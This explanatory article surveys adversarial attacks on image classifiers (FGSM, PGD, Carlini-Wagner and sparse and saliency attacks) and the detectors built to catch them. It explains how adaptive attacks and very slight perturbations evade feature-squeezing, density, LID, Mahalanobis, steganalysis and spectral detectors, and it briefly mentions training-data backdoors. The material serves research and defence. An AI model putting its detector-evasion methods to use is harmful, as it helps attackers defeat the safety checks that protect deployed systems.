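# How adversarial images avoid detection: methods in pixel space, feature space and the frequency domain

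## What makes an adversarial example stealthy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, while a person would still label it correctly. Most of the research concerns images and neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks in Images* (Dai, 2026) dates the discovery in deep networks to 2013. The best-known illustration came a year later, when *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) added faint noise to a photograph. The noise changed the values in the image by .007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the result, in which the network labels a panda a gibbon although a person still sees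 the same panda.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes adversarial examples as evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model without changing its training. The attacker often has to get past more than the classifier. A person may look at the image, a separate program may screen it, or a second model may give its own label. The word "imperceptible" therefore means little unless it is clear which of these checks the image is supposed to pass.

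### Measuring the change

Write f for the classifier, x for a benign image, y for its correct label and d for the perturbation, which is the difference between the altered image and the benign one. Then x + d is an adversarial example if

f(x + d) ≠ y and ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

provided that x + d is still a valid image, with every value between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). The number ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. This is the untargeted version, in which any wrong label will do. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong label t, so that f(x + d) = t.

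The double bars stand for a norm, a single number for the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed, however much each of them changed.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares and take the root.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, with no limit on how many values change.

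Different norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. If these are scaled from 0 to 1, changing one pixel from black to white gives an L0 of 1 (counted in pixels), an L2 of about 1.7 and an L-infinity of 1, the maximum. Shifting every number by 8/255 instead gives an L0 of 50,176, an L2 of about 12.2 and an L-infinity of about 0.03. The shift is about seven times as large as the single-pixel change by L2, but about one thirty-second as large by L-infinity.

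None of these numbers measures what people see, and Carlini and Wagner don't claim that any does. Dai's general definition leaves out the norm and counts as adversarial any realistic-looking image that the model labels differently from an "oracle", in practice a human judge. This is closer to what people usually mean, but an attack program cannot compute it, which is a good reason to keep using norms. *A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision* (Xu, Lu and Wang, 2025) describes attacks that compromise by limiting a perceptual score, such as one that compares the luminance, contrast and structure of two images.

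### Finding a perturbation

A tiny change can have a large effect because an image holds so many numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a single unit that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker raises each input with a positive weight by ε and lowers each input with a negative weight by ε, all the changes push the sum the same way. The sum then rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. With 150,528 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and an ε of .007, that comes to about 10.5. Random noise of the same size would typically move the sum by only about 0.03, because its changes mostly cancel out.

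The **fast gradient sign method** applies this to a whole network. The loss L(x, y) measures how far the network's output for image x is from the label y. Its gradient gives, for each value in the image, the direction of change that would increase the loss. The method takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Each value with a nonzero gradient changes by exactly ε, so the method reaches the L-infinity limit in one step. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = .25 to raise a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9 percent. That ε is large, but people can still read the digits easily. A targeted attack instead steps in the direction that lowers the loss for the label t.

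Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat that method as the one-step case of **projected gradient descent** (PGD). PGD takes many smaller steps of size α and after each one pulls the image back inside the budget:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))).

Under an L-infinity budget, the projection Π clips each value to within ε of the original. The search starts from a random point inside the budget. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out a few isolated perturbations with much higher loss that such a search would miss.

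The **Carlini-Wagner attack** turns the problem round. PGD fixes the budget and looks for the worst error within it, whereas this attack fixes the error and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes it. In its L2 form it minimises

‖d‖² + c · ℓ(x + d), where ℓ(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

Z stands for the logits, the class scores a network computes before turning them into probabilities. The difference inside ℓ is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the target class t. If those scores are 5 and 3, ℓ is 2. When the two scores are equal, ℓ is 0, and if κ is also 0, raising the target's score further does not reduce ℓ. With a larger κ, the target has to lead by a margin, which yields what Carlini and Wagner call high-confidence examples. A binary search looks for the smallest constant c that still changes the label, because a larger c makes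 the perturbation bigger than necessary. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a standard image classifier, give wrong labels by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

### Three observers

All three attacks keep a norm small in the hope that a *person* will notice nothing. That person may be able to compare the altered image with the original, or may see only the altered image. Dai therefore distinguishes between images that can't be told apart from an original and images that merely look natural.

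An *automatic detector* runs beside the classifier and looks for traces of tampering. It accepts an input as benign or rejects it as adversarial, without having to determine the correct label. A *label check* gets a label for the input from another model and rejects the input if that label is wrong or inconsistent, so it can work without a description of what tampering looks like.

A detector can catch an adversarial image that a person would not notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) altered MNIST digits with their own attack, without trying to evade detection. A network retrained with an extra class for adversarial inputs caught 98.5 percent of them, although their average L2 distance from the originals was only 2.05. Digits altered to evade a different detector got past it, but their average distance rose to 3.81, at which Carlini and Wagner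 judged that people begin to notice the changes.

Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, found the same split between two attacks. SimBA searches for changes in pixel space, and SimBA-DCT runs the same search over wave patterns. Both had an L-infinity budget of 0.1. The team tested the images with a detector trained on frequency spectra and asked 127 people how altered they looked. SimBA-DCT hid its changes well from people but less well from the detector, while SimBA did the reverse. The experiment was narrow, with 150 cat pictures per attack, altered to make a classifier label them as dogs. But both attacks used the same search strategy and budget, so the reversal probably came from making the changes in pixels or in wave patterns.

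The closest evidence for the label check is older. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinary network misclassified 89.4 percent of their MNIST adversarial examples. A second network, which they had trained on adversarial examples, misclassified 19.6 percent of the examples made on the ordinary network. So at least roughly 70 percent of the images must have received a wrong label from the first network and the right label from the second. A defender who compared the two labels would have caught those images without checking the pixels for noise.

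### What the attacker knows

How hard a detector is to pass depends on what the attacker knows about it. Carlini and Wagner set out three levels in their 2017 paper:

- With *zero knowledge*, the attacker works against the classifier alone, unaware that a detector exists.
- With *limited knowledge*, the attacker knows which detection scheme is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
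- With *perfect knowledge*, the attacker also has the detector's parameters and can optimise against classifier and detector together.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. The levels of attacker knowledge are easy to confuse with the terms white-box, grey-box and black-box, which NIST also uses. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little or none and can at most send queries, and a grey-box attacker is anywhere in between. NIST classifies adaptive attacks as white-box. But Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker has complete access to the classifier and is unaware only of the detector. A paper can therefore correctly describe its attack as white-box even if it tested the detector against the weakest type of attacker.

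Testing the levels in order also saves work. A detector that misses attacks from someone unaware of it will also miss attacks from anyone better informed. Limited knowledge is worth testing only when a detector works against attackers with zero knowledge but fails against those with perfect knowledge.

An attacker who cannot see inside the target model can train a surrogate model, attack that, and try the resulting images on the target. This is called transfer, and it often works, even between networks with different designs and training data. Xu and colleagues count such attacks as black-box, while Dai calls them grey-box because the attacker usually needs the training data to build the surrogate.

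Adversarial examples need more distortion to transfer between networks. To simulate transfer, Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half, trained one network on each half, and attacked one with examples made on the other. The attack succeeded 98 percent of the time, at a mean L2 distance of 5.1. A distance of 2.05 had been enough against a network whose internals they could see, and people begin to notice changes at 3.81. So an example strong enough to fool a second network, as a label check requires, may be one that a person would spot. Whether people would notice seems to depend on the images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, transferable examples needed about four times the usual distortion, but Carlini and Wagner still could not see changes of that size.

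Transfer also does not work equally well in both directions. Goodfellow and colleagues measured a 19.6 percent error rate when they transferred adversarial examples from the ordinary network to the adversarially trained one, and 40.9 percent in the other direction.

### Features and frequencies

Each intermediate layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into a new description of the image, made up of numbers called features. The final layer outputs the logits. Features in the later layers reflect the content of a picture more than its exact pixels. A tiny perturbation has to grow as it passes through the network, because it must change the logits enough to change the predicted class. Somewhere between the pixels and the logits, the features of the altered panda stop resembling those of other pandas, and a detector can look for that.

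Another description is the frequency spectrum, which records how much of an image varies slowly across space and how much varies quickly. Low frequencies carry the overall structure, such as a bright sky over a dark field. High frequencies carry fine detail and also fine noise. Three transforms compute such a description:

- The Fourier transform writes the image as a sum of waves that run across the whole picture. In the usual plot, as in *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), the centre is the constant part and the edges are the highest frequencies.
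- The discrete cosine transform uses only cosine waves. JPEG compression applies it to small blocks of the image.
- The wavelet transform uses short ripples, each confined to one area, so it records where a rapid change sits as well as how rapid it is.

A block of two by two pixels, all with the value 100, shows why this matters. One perturbation adds 1 to every pixel. Another adds 1 to the top-left and bottom-right pixels and subtracts 1 from the other two, like a checkerboard. On a block this small, the three transforms are the same up to scaling, and each measures how much of each of four patterns is present in the perturbation. The amount of a pattern is half the sum of the four pixel changes, after each change is multiplied by the pattern's +1 or −1 at that pixel.

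| | +1 everywhere | +1/−1 checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 2 | 2 |
| L-infinity norm | 1 | 1 |
| Constant pattern (lowest frequency) | 2 | 0 |
| Left minus right | 0 | 0 |
| Top minus bottom | 0 | 0 |
| Checkerboard pattern (highest frequency) | 0 | 2 |
| Block after averaging to one pixel | 101 | 100 |

The two perturbations have the same size under every norm in the definition, including L0, because both change all four pixels by the same magnitude. Their frequency spectra do not overlap. Shrinking the image also separates them, because averaging the block into one pixel keeps the uniform change in full and cancels the checkerboard.

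*Checkerboard* (2026) found a similar effect in full-size images. It studies backdoors, patterns that an attacker plants in training data to trigger a chosen label later. Deleting the high-frequency cosine coefficients suppressed a checkerboard that alternates at every pixel, but a lower-frequency version was affected much less. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) describes JPEG as using the cosine transform to find and remove high-frequency signals, which is where adversarial noise tends to lie. Carlini and Wagner found that even a simple blur, which replaces each pixel with the average of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, undid 80 percent of their low-confidence adversarial examples when the attacker had not planned for it.

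Changes to an image's low frequencies can still be detected. SimBA-DCT puts most of its changes there, and Panebianco and colleagues could see them in the spectrum as a bright square.

### Counting successes

Four measures recur in the experiments:

- The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the target model misclassifies.
- The evasion rate is the share of adversarial examples that a detector accepts as benign.
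- The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the detector wrongly rejects.
- The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random adversarial input above a random benign one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork.

An attacker needs the same image to fool the classifier and evade the detector. The separate rates of success and evasion do not determine how often both happen. If 90 percent of the images in a batch fool the classifier and 50 percent evade the detector, between 40 and 50 percent do both.

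An evasion rate also depends on where the defender sets the threshold. Most detectors produce a score, and a stricter threshold catches more adversarial inputs but also rejects more benign ones. The ROC curve plots the share of adversarial inputs caught against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC summarizes the curve in one number.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well a detector catches adversarial images. Against one attack, the spectral detector of Panebianco and colleagues had an accuracy of 87 percent but an AUC of 0.50, and it caught only about 1 percent of the adversarial images. These figures are consistent only if about 87 percent of the test images were benign, so that a detector could score well by accepting nearly everything. Against SimBA-DCT, the same kind of detector reached an accuracy of 93 percent and an AUC of 0.73, but caught only 47 percent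 of the adversarial images. High accuracy reflected good detection only for the Square Attack, which overlays large squares on the image. The AUC for that attack was 0.96, and the detector caught 91 percent of the adversarial images.

The AUC is also flawed because it gives weight to cut-offs that produce too many false positives for any working service. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of adversarial inputs caught at a false positive rate of 1 percent, but even that rate is too high when adversarial images are rare. If a service receives a million images and a hundred of them are adversarial, it would reject about 10,000 benign images to catch, at best, those hundred.

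## How detectors look for adversarial images

Detectors differ in what their scores measure and in what the defender needs to set them up. Some need only benign images, while others need examples of attacks and may miss attacks that were not among those examples.

The best-known detectors date from 2017 to 2021. Their published results show only how each detector did against the attacks and networks of its time, but the methods are still in use. For example, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a paper about language models, calls the Mahalanobis distance a standard score for detecting adversarial examples.

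The tests also often use the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random starting point, and DeepFool. DeepFool steps towards the nearest class boundary and stops as soon as the label changes, so its perturbations are very small. Unless otherwise noted, the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

### Comparing predictions before and after a harmless change

A defender can look for adversarial images by running the classifier on each image and on a simplified copy, such as a slightly blurred one, and comparing the results. Slight blurring does not normally change the label of an ordinary photograph, but it may well change the label of an adversarial image, because the wrong label depends on small details in the pixels.

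*Feature Squeezing* (2017) uses three kinds of simplification, which it calls squeezers:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds each value to one of a few levels. With one bit, every value becomes 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 has no effect on a pixel that was originally below 0.2 or above 0.8.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, which removes isolated specks.
- Non-local smoothing looks for similar patches across a larger area and averages them.

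The score adds up the differences between the two sets of class probabilities:

s(x) = Σᵢ |g(x)ᵢ − g(x′)ᵢ|,

where g gives the probabilities and x′ is the squeezed copy. If the classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before squeezing and 0.2 and 0.8 afterwards, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The maximum is 2, when the classifier is certain both times but of different classes.

No single squeezer works against every attack. On MNIST, one-bit rounding caught all the L2 Carlini-Wagner examples but only about 56 percent of the L0 ones, which change a few pixels a lot. Median smoothing with a 3-by-3 window caught at least 89 percent of the L0 examples. So the full detector runs several squeezers and keeps the highest score.

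The threshold comes from benign images alone: it is the score that no more than 5 percent of them exceed. This punishes squeezers that damage benign images. On CIFAR-10, one-bit rounding changed the predictions for benign images so much that the threshold had to be 1.9997, almost the maximum, and the detector caught only 1.3 percent of the adversarial examples. The best combinations did much better on held-out images:

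| Dataset | Threshold | Adversarial examples caught | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% | 0.96 |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% | 0.94 |

The feature squeezing detector did much worse on some attacks than its overall detection rates suggest. On CIFAR-10 it caught every L2 Carlini-Wagner example, but only 55 percent of those from BIM and 21 percent of those from the fast gradient sign method, which was the oldest and simplest attack tested and the hardest to catch. The paper's tentative explanation is that these two attacks make larger changes, while the squeezers are suited to undoing small ones. Two later papers deliberately evaded the detector. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) used an adaptive attack, and *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) used stronger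 settings of existing attacks.

A defender can also train a network to make the second copy. Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds an image from the list. The usual training goal is to make the rebuilt image match the original pixel by pixel. Vacanti and Van Looveren considered this a mistake, because a faithful copy of an adversarial image may well keep the perturbation. They trained theirs to preserve the classifier's output instead. With M(x) for the class probabilities and A(x) for the rebuilt image, training minimises

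D(M(x) ‖ M(A(x))), where D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is 0 when the classifier gives the image and its copy the same probabilities, and about 1.76 when it gives 0.9 and 0.1 for the image but 0.1 and 0.9 for the copy. Training uses only benign images and leaves the classifier unchanged. It does not require the copy to look like the original, so a rebuilt adversarial image can look like noise to a person even when the classifier labels it correctly.

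The same divergence is the detection score, and the defender again sets the threshold by limiting the false positive rate on benign images. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system replaces the image's label with the label of the rebuilt copy. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the detection AUC was 0.999 on MNIST and 0.93 on CIFAR-10. The attack had cut the accuracy of a strong CIFAR-10 classifier from 93 percent to 0, and using the rebuilt copies raised it to 80 percent. Copies from an autoencoder with the usual pixel-matching goal raised it to only 16.5 percent, which supports the argument against that goal.

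Vacanti and Van Looveren also tested an attacker with full access to the autoencoder, and the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.77. But this attacker tried to make the classifier mislabel the rebuilt image. The classifier still labelled 90.6 percent of the altered images correctly, so most of them were not adversarial examples. To evade the detector, an attacker would need the classifier to give the altered image and its rebuilt copy the same wrong label, which this experiment did not test.

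A high detector score does not prove that anyone attacked the image. On CIFAR-10 photographs with ordinary noise, blur or changes in brightness, the average score was roughly three to six times as high when the damage changed the classifier's label from correct to wrong.

Both detectors rely on the assumption that a wrong label changes more easily than a correct one when the image is squeezed or rebuilt. The assumption fails for any adversarial image that keeps its wrong label afterward.

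### Measuring distance in feature space

A detector can also compare the features that the network computes for an image before making its prediction with those of benign training images, usually images in the predicted class. If the network labels a panda a gibbon, the detector checks whether the image's features look like those of real gibbons.

**Kernel density** measures how crowded the neighbourhood is. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, start from the idea that natural images occupy only a thin sheet, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. A perturbation that means nothing to a person should push an image off that sheet. Let φ(x) be the features in the last hidden layer, t the predicted class and Xₜ the training images of that class. The density is

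K(x) = Σ over s in Xₜ of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²).

Each training image adds nearly 1 if its features are close to those of x and nearly 0 if they are far away. The bandwidth σ sets what counts as close. The detector rejects images whose density is too low.

When Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits through the steps of BIM, the density under the correct class fell and the density under the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed near the point where the label changed. Density can miss an attack that continues far enough, because the image may end up close to real members of the wrong class. They therefore added a second score by switching off random parts of the network 50 times and measuring how much the predictions varied. Each score can catch images that the other misses. Only 4 percent of the CIFAR-10 images from a long run of BIM had more variable predictions than their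 originals, but 98.8 percent had a lower density. A logistic regression, which weighs the scores and combines them into a probability, reached an overall AUC of 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10, but it has to be trained on adversarial examples.

Even the central claim, that perturbation lowers density, depends on the attack. Feinman and colleagues found that it held for 92.4 percent of their CIFAR-10 examples made with the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which had an average L2 distance of 2.70. When Carlini and Wagner took the closest adversarial example to each CIFAR image, 80 percent of these examples had a higher density than the original image. The size of the perturbation probably explains much of the difference.

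**Local intrinsic dimensionality** (LID) measures how the neighbours are spread out. The idea comes from geometry. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8, so the growth rate reveals the number of dimensions. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, apply this to the number of data points within a given distance. If F(r) is the share of points within distance r, the dimension at that distance is r·F′(r)/F(r), and LID is its limit as r shrinks to zero. In practice they estimate it from the distances r₁ to rₖ to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

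LID(x) ≈ −1 / [(1/k) · Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / rₖ)].

The estimate is about 1.4 for three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, and about 7.1 for three at distances 3, 3.5 and 4. A high estimate means the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, as is typical in a space of many dimensions.

Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). A perturbation can change every pixel independently, so it tends to move the image off the low-dimensional manifold of natural images, to a place where its neighbours come from several manifolds. Measuring density can miss this change. In one of their illustrations, a normal point and an adversarial point had the same density and the same average distance to their neighbours, but the LID estimate was 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

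The detector compares each test image with a random batch of 100 benign training images, usually taking the 20 nearest as neighbours. It computes one estimate for every layer of the network and passes the estimates to a logistic regression. The regression's training data includes benign images, adversarial images and images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes, so that the detector does not learn to reject every noisy image. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.99 for the Carlini-Wagner attack but only 0.82 for a version of the fast gradient method.

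Ma and colleagues also attacked their own detector, by adding an LID term to the quantity that the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises. The attack failed at least 95.7 percent of the time on each dataset. This is limited evidence that the detector is robust, since an attack can also fail because it was badly designed. Ma and colleagues called their results preliminary and had left the attacks at their default settings. Soon afterwards, in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) varied the confidence of the adversarial examples and reported limits to the method. They also found it ineffective on examples made on a different network.

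The **Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an image lies from the average of a class, in units that depend on how much benign images vary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ꜀ of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The matrix records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The squared distance to class c is

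d²(x) = (f(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ꜀),

where f(x) is the feature vector of the image. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class.

Suppose there are only two features, the class mean is (0, 0), and Σ is diagonal, with a variance of 4 for the first feature and 1 for the second. An image with features (2, 2) has a squared distance of 2²/4 + 2²/1 = 5, and one with features (2, 0) has a squared distance of 2²/4 + 0 = 1. Ordinary squared distances would be 8 and 4. The second feature contributes four times as much as the first to the score of (2, 2), because benign images rarely lie that far from the mean along it. With a threshold of 3, the detector would reject (2, 2) and accept (2, 0).

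Lee and colleagues compute such a score at several depths in the network and use logistic regression to weight the scores. Before scoring an image, they also change its pixels slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class, which they found can separate normal from abnormal inputs more clearly. When they trained the regression on examples of the same attack they tested, the AUC for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 was at least 0.996 for the fast gradient sign method and BIM, 0.96 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.92 for DeepFool. When they trained it only on the fast gradient sign method, the AUC fell to 0.94 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.78 for DeepFool.

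All three scores assume that the features of an adversarial image differ measurably from those of benign images because they are too isolated, too evenly surrounded or too far from any class average. An attacker can violate this assumption by making an image whose features resemble those of benign images in the wrong class.

### Finding traces in pixels and spectra

Some detectors ignore how the network responds to an image and check the image itself for signs of tampering. Steganography hides a message in a picture by changing its pixels slightly, and steganalysis is the search for such changes. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier compared adversarial examples to accidental steganography. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) built on this comparison by using two existing steganalysis methods to detect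 adversarial images.

SPAM and the spatial rich model (SRM) both rely on the fact that neighbouring pixels in a photograph are related. SPAM, the simpler method, subtracts each pixel from its neighbour and measures how likely each difference is, given the two differences before it. It uses only the seven differences from −3 to 3, so three consecutive differences have 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 possible combinations. Averaging the horizontal and vertical directions into one set and the diagonals into another gives 686 numbers per image. SRM predicts each pixel from its neighbours in 45 ways and counts how often each combination of four errors occurs, which gives 34,671 numbers. A group of simple linear classifiers then learns to separate benign images from adversarial ones.

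Liu and colleagues improved both methods by giving more weight to pixels that an attack would probably change. They tested the methods on 10,000 held-out ImageNet photographs. Even when the fast gradient sign method changed each pixel value by only 2 out of 255, the weighted SRM correctly classified about 98 percent of both benign and adversarial images. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, it correctly classified 92.3 percent of benign images and 93.4 percent of adversarial ones, compared with 70 and 68 percent for plain SPAM.

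The Carlini-Wagner detector is slow because it has to run attacks on each incoming image to estimate which pixels a Carlini-Wagner attack would change. Liu and colleagues did this for 100 target classes, and *Feature Squeezing* reports that each such attack took more than 20 seconds on an ImageNet photograph. At that speed, checking one image would take over half an hour, though newer hardware would be faster. Each detector was also specific to one attack. Liu and colleagues suggest running several side by side, but rejecting every image that any of them flags would mean rejecting at least the 7.7 percent of benign images that the Carlini-Wagner detector wrongly flags. The method also does poorly on images as small as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have too few pixels for reliable statistics.

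A perturbation that looks random in the pixels can still leave a regular pattern in the frequency spectrum. In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) apply the Fourier transform to each colour channel of an image. This splits the channel into waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). Their simplest detector feeds all the magnitudes into a logistic regression and needs no access to the classifier. They trained a separate detector for each attack, on pairs of benign and adversarial images.

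On CIFAR-10, this detector reached an AUC of at least 0.98 for the fast gradient sign method, BIM and PGD, with a perturbation budget of 0.03. For DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which look for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, its AUC was 0.61 and 0.56, little better than chance. The phases of the image were useless for detecting any of the five attacks.

Harder and colleagues then took the spectra of feature maps, the grids of numbers that a network's intermediate layers compute. The AUC for DeepFool rose steadily with depth, from 0.62 at the input and first layer to 0.95 at the last layers. This fits the expectation that a tiny perturbation must grow as it passes through the network. A detector that combined the phases from several layers reached an AUC of 0.92 for DeepFool and 0.93 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. They left open the question of how it would perform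 against an adaptive attack.

Harder and colleagues also tested which frequencies revealed the attacks. For BIM, the lowest and highest quarters of the spectrum gave an AUC of only 0.54 and 0.59, while either of the two middle quarters gave at least 0.98. They concluded that adversarial perturbations lie mainly in the middle frequencies, but they may have mislabelled the frequency axis. Their formula numbers the waves along each axis of the image from 0 to 31, and wave 31 has the same low frequency as wave 1 but runs the opposite way. The highest frequencies are in the middle, around 16. If they cut the spectrum into quarters in that order, their "middle" frequencies were really the high ones. That would explain why both outer quarters gave results near chance and both inner quarters gave nearly perfect ones.

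Steganalysis and spectral detectors rely on attacks disturbing the statistics of natural images in much the same way as the attacks in the training data. Smaller changes leave a weaker trace, and different kinds of changes may leave a trace that the detector was not trained to recognize.

### The same detectors in different tests

The reported numbers depend heavily on who did the testing. Three of the papers report the AUC of their own detector and of earlier ones for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10:

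| Detector | Ma and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Harder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density plus an uncertainty score | 0.94 | 0.56 | – |
| LID | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Phase spectra of feature maps | – | – | 0.93 |

In every column, the best detector is the one that the paper introduced. This does not necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake, because the tests used different networks, attack settings and uncertainty scores (top row). But a detector's AUC in the paper that proposed it is probably close to the highest it will reach.

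Another comparison also covers feature squeezing and SRM. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space*, tested both on ImageNet, along with LID and the Mahalanobis distance. They were not neutral either: two of them had helped to write the steganalysis paper by Liu and colleagues, and they had a new detector of their own to promote. Besides PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, they used two newer attacks that make very slight changes, DDN and EAD. The table gives the detection accuracy, for which guesswork would be 50 percent if half the images are benign:

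| Attack | Feature squeezing | LID | Mahalanobis | SRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 95.6% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 55.5% | 64.3% | 68.9% | 87.2% |
| DDN | 69.6% | 61.4% | 68.5% | 65.6% |
| EAD | 54.8% | 60.9% | 68.7% | 74.8% |

These detectors are all excellent at catching PGD, which uses its whole perturbation budget even when a smaller change would fool the classifier, but none reliably catches DDN or EAD. An attack paper that reports evading one of them with very slight perturbations has therefore shown little, because existing attacks with similarly slight perturbations could often evade it too, without being designed to.

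Detectors that learn from examples can also fail on attacks that were not in their training data. In tests by Chen and colleagues, SRM often fell to around 50 percent when they trained it on one attack and tested it on another. Harder and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector recognised BIM perfectly after training on the fast gradient sign method, but its AUC for the fast gradient sign method was only 0.20 after training on BIM. An AUC that low means it usually rated the adversarial images as more normal than the benign ones.

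Chen and colleagues noticed that slight perturbations leave a trace in the classifier's output. When an attack stops just past the class boundary, the top logit barely exceeds the runner-up. Their detector combines two networks, one that examines the pixels and one that examines a gradient reflecting how confident the classifier is. Together they detected DDN with 91.5 percent accuracy and the Carlini-Wagner attack with 96.1 percent. Without the pixel network, accuracy on the Carlini-Wagner attack fell to 68.5 percent but hardly changed on DDN. Without the gradient network, accuracy on DDN fell to 76.2 percent. Raising κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label, which helps the image evade the gradient network, but it also takes a larger perturbation, which is easier to find in the pixels.

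## Hiding the changes from people in pixel space

An adversarial image can stay within its perturbation budget and still look grainy, because the budget gives the attack no reason to prefer a clean-looking perturbation over any other within the limit. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Yang Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes how, under an L-infinity limit, attacks that follow the gradient push a large share of the perturbation's values all the way to +ε or −ε, which people see as coloured speckle and ripples along edges.

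How visible a change is also depends on its position and colour channel, which a norm does not take into account. Dai's thesis notes that people notice a change in a smooth area such as sky more easily than the same change in a busy texture, and that they are more sensitive to some colour channels than to others.

Most papers on less visible attacks measure visibility with image-quality scores instead of asking people, and few of them test a detector.

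### Choosing which pixels to change

Sparse attacks minimise the L0 norm, the number of pixels that change. At the extreme, the one-pixel attack searches for the single pixel that most influences the classifier. But L0 does not limit how much a pixel can change, and a white dot on a black background is easy to see. Croce and Hein, whose work Dai summarises, therefore limit L-infinity as well, so that few pixels change and none changes much.

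According to Dai's summary, Luo and colleagues favour changing pixels in highly textured areas. They measure the texture around a pixel as the standard deviation of the values in a small square of neighbours. Suppose, for example, that an attack divides each change by this standard deviation and minimises the total. A change of 4 adds 2 to the total in a patch of sky with a standard deviation of 2, but only 0.2 in gravel with a standard deviation of 20.

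Dai's **Saliency Attack** confines the changes to the main object in the picture, because a classifier's output depends mostly on that object. The attacker sees only the classifier's scores. A separate network first marks the object's pixels. The attack divides the marked area into blocks, tries raising or lowering the pixel values in each block by ε, and ranks the blocks by their effect on the scores. It then splits the most effective block into smaller ones and tries reversing the change in each, keeping the reversals that help. It repeats this with the next-best block, and so on, until the label changes or the queries run out.

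The search increases a score equal to the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. This score doesn't measure how visible the changes are. The changes stay small because the search starts with single blocks and stops as soon as it succeeds.

Dai compared it with the Square Attack on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using the Inception v3 classifier, an ε of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. MAD (most apparent distortion) is an image-quality score where lower is better. Dai counts changes that score 30 or less as practically invisible, a limit chosen by looking at example images.

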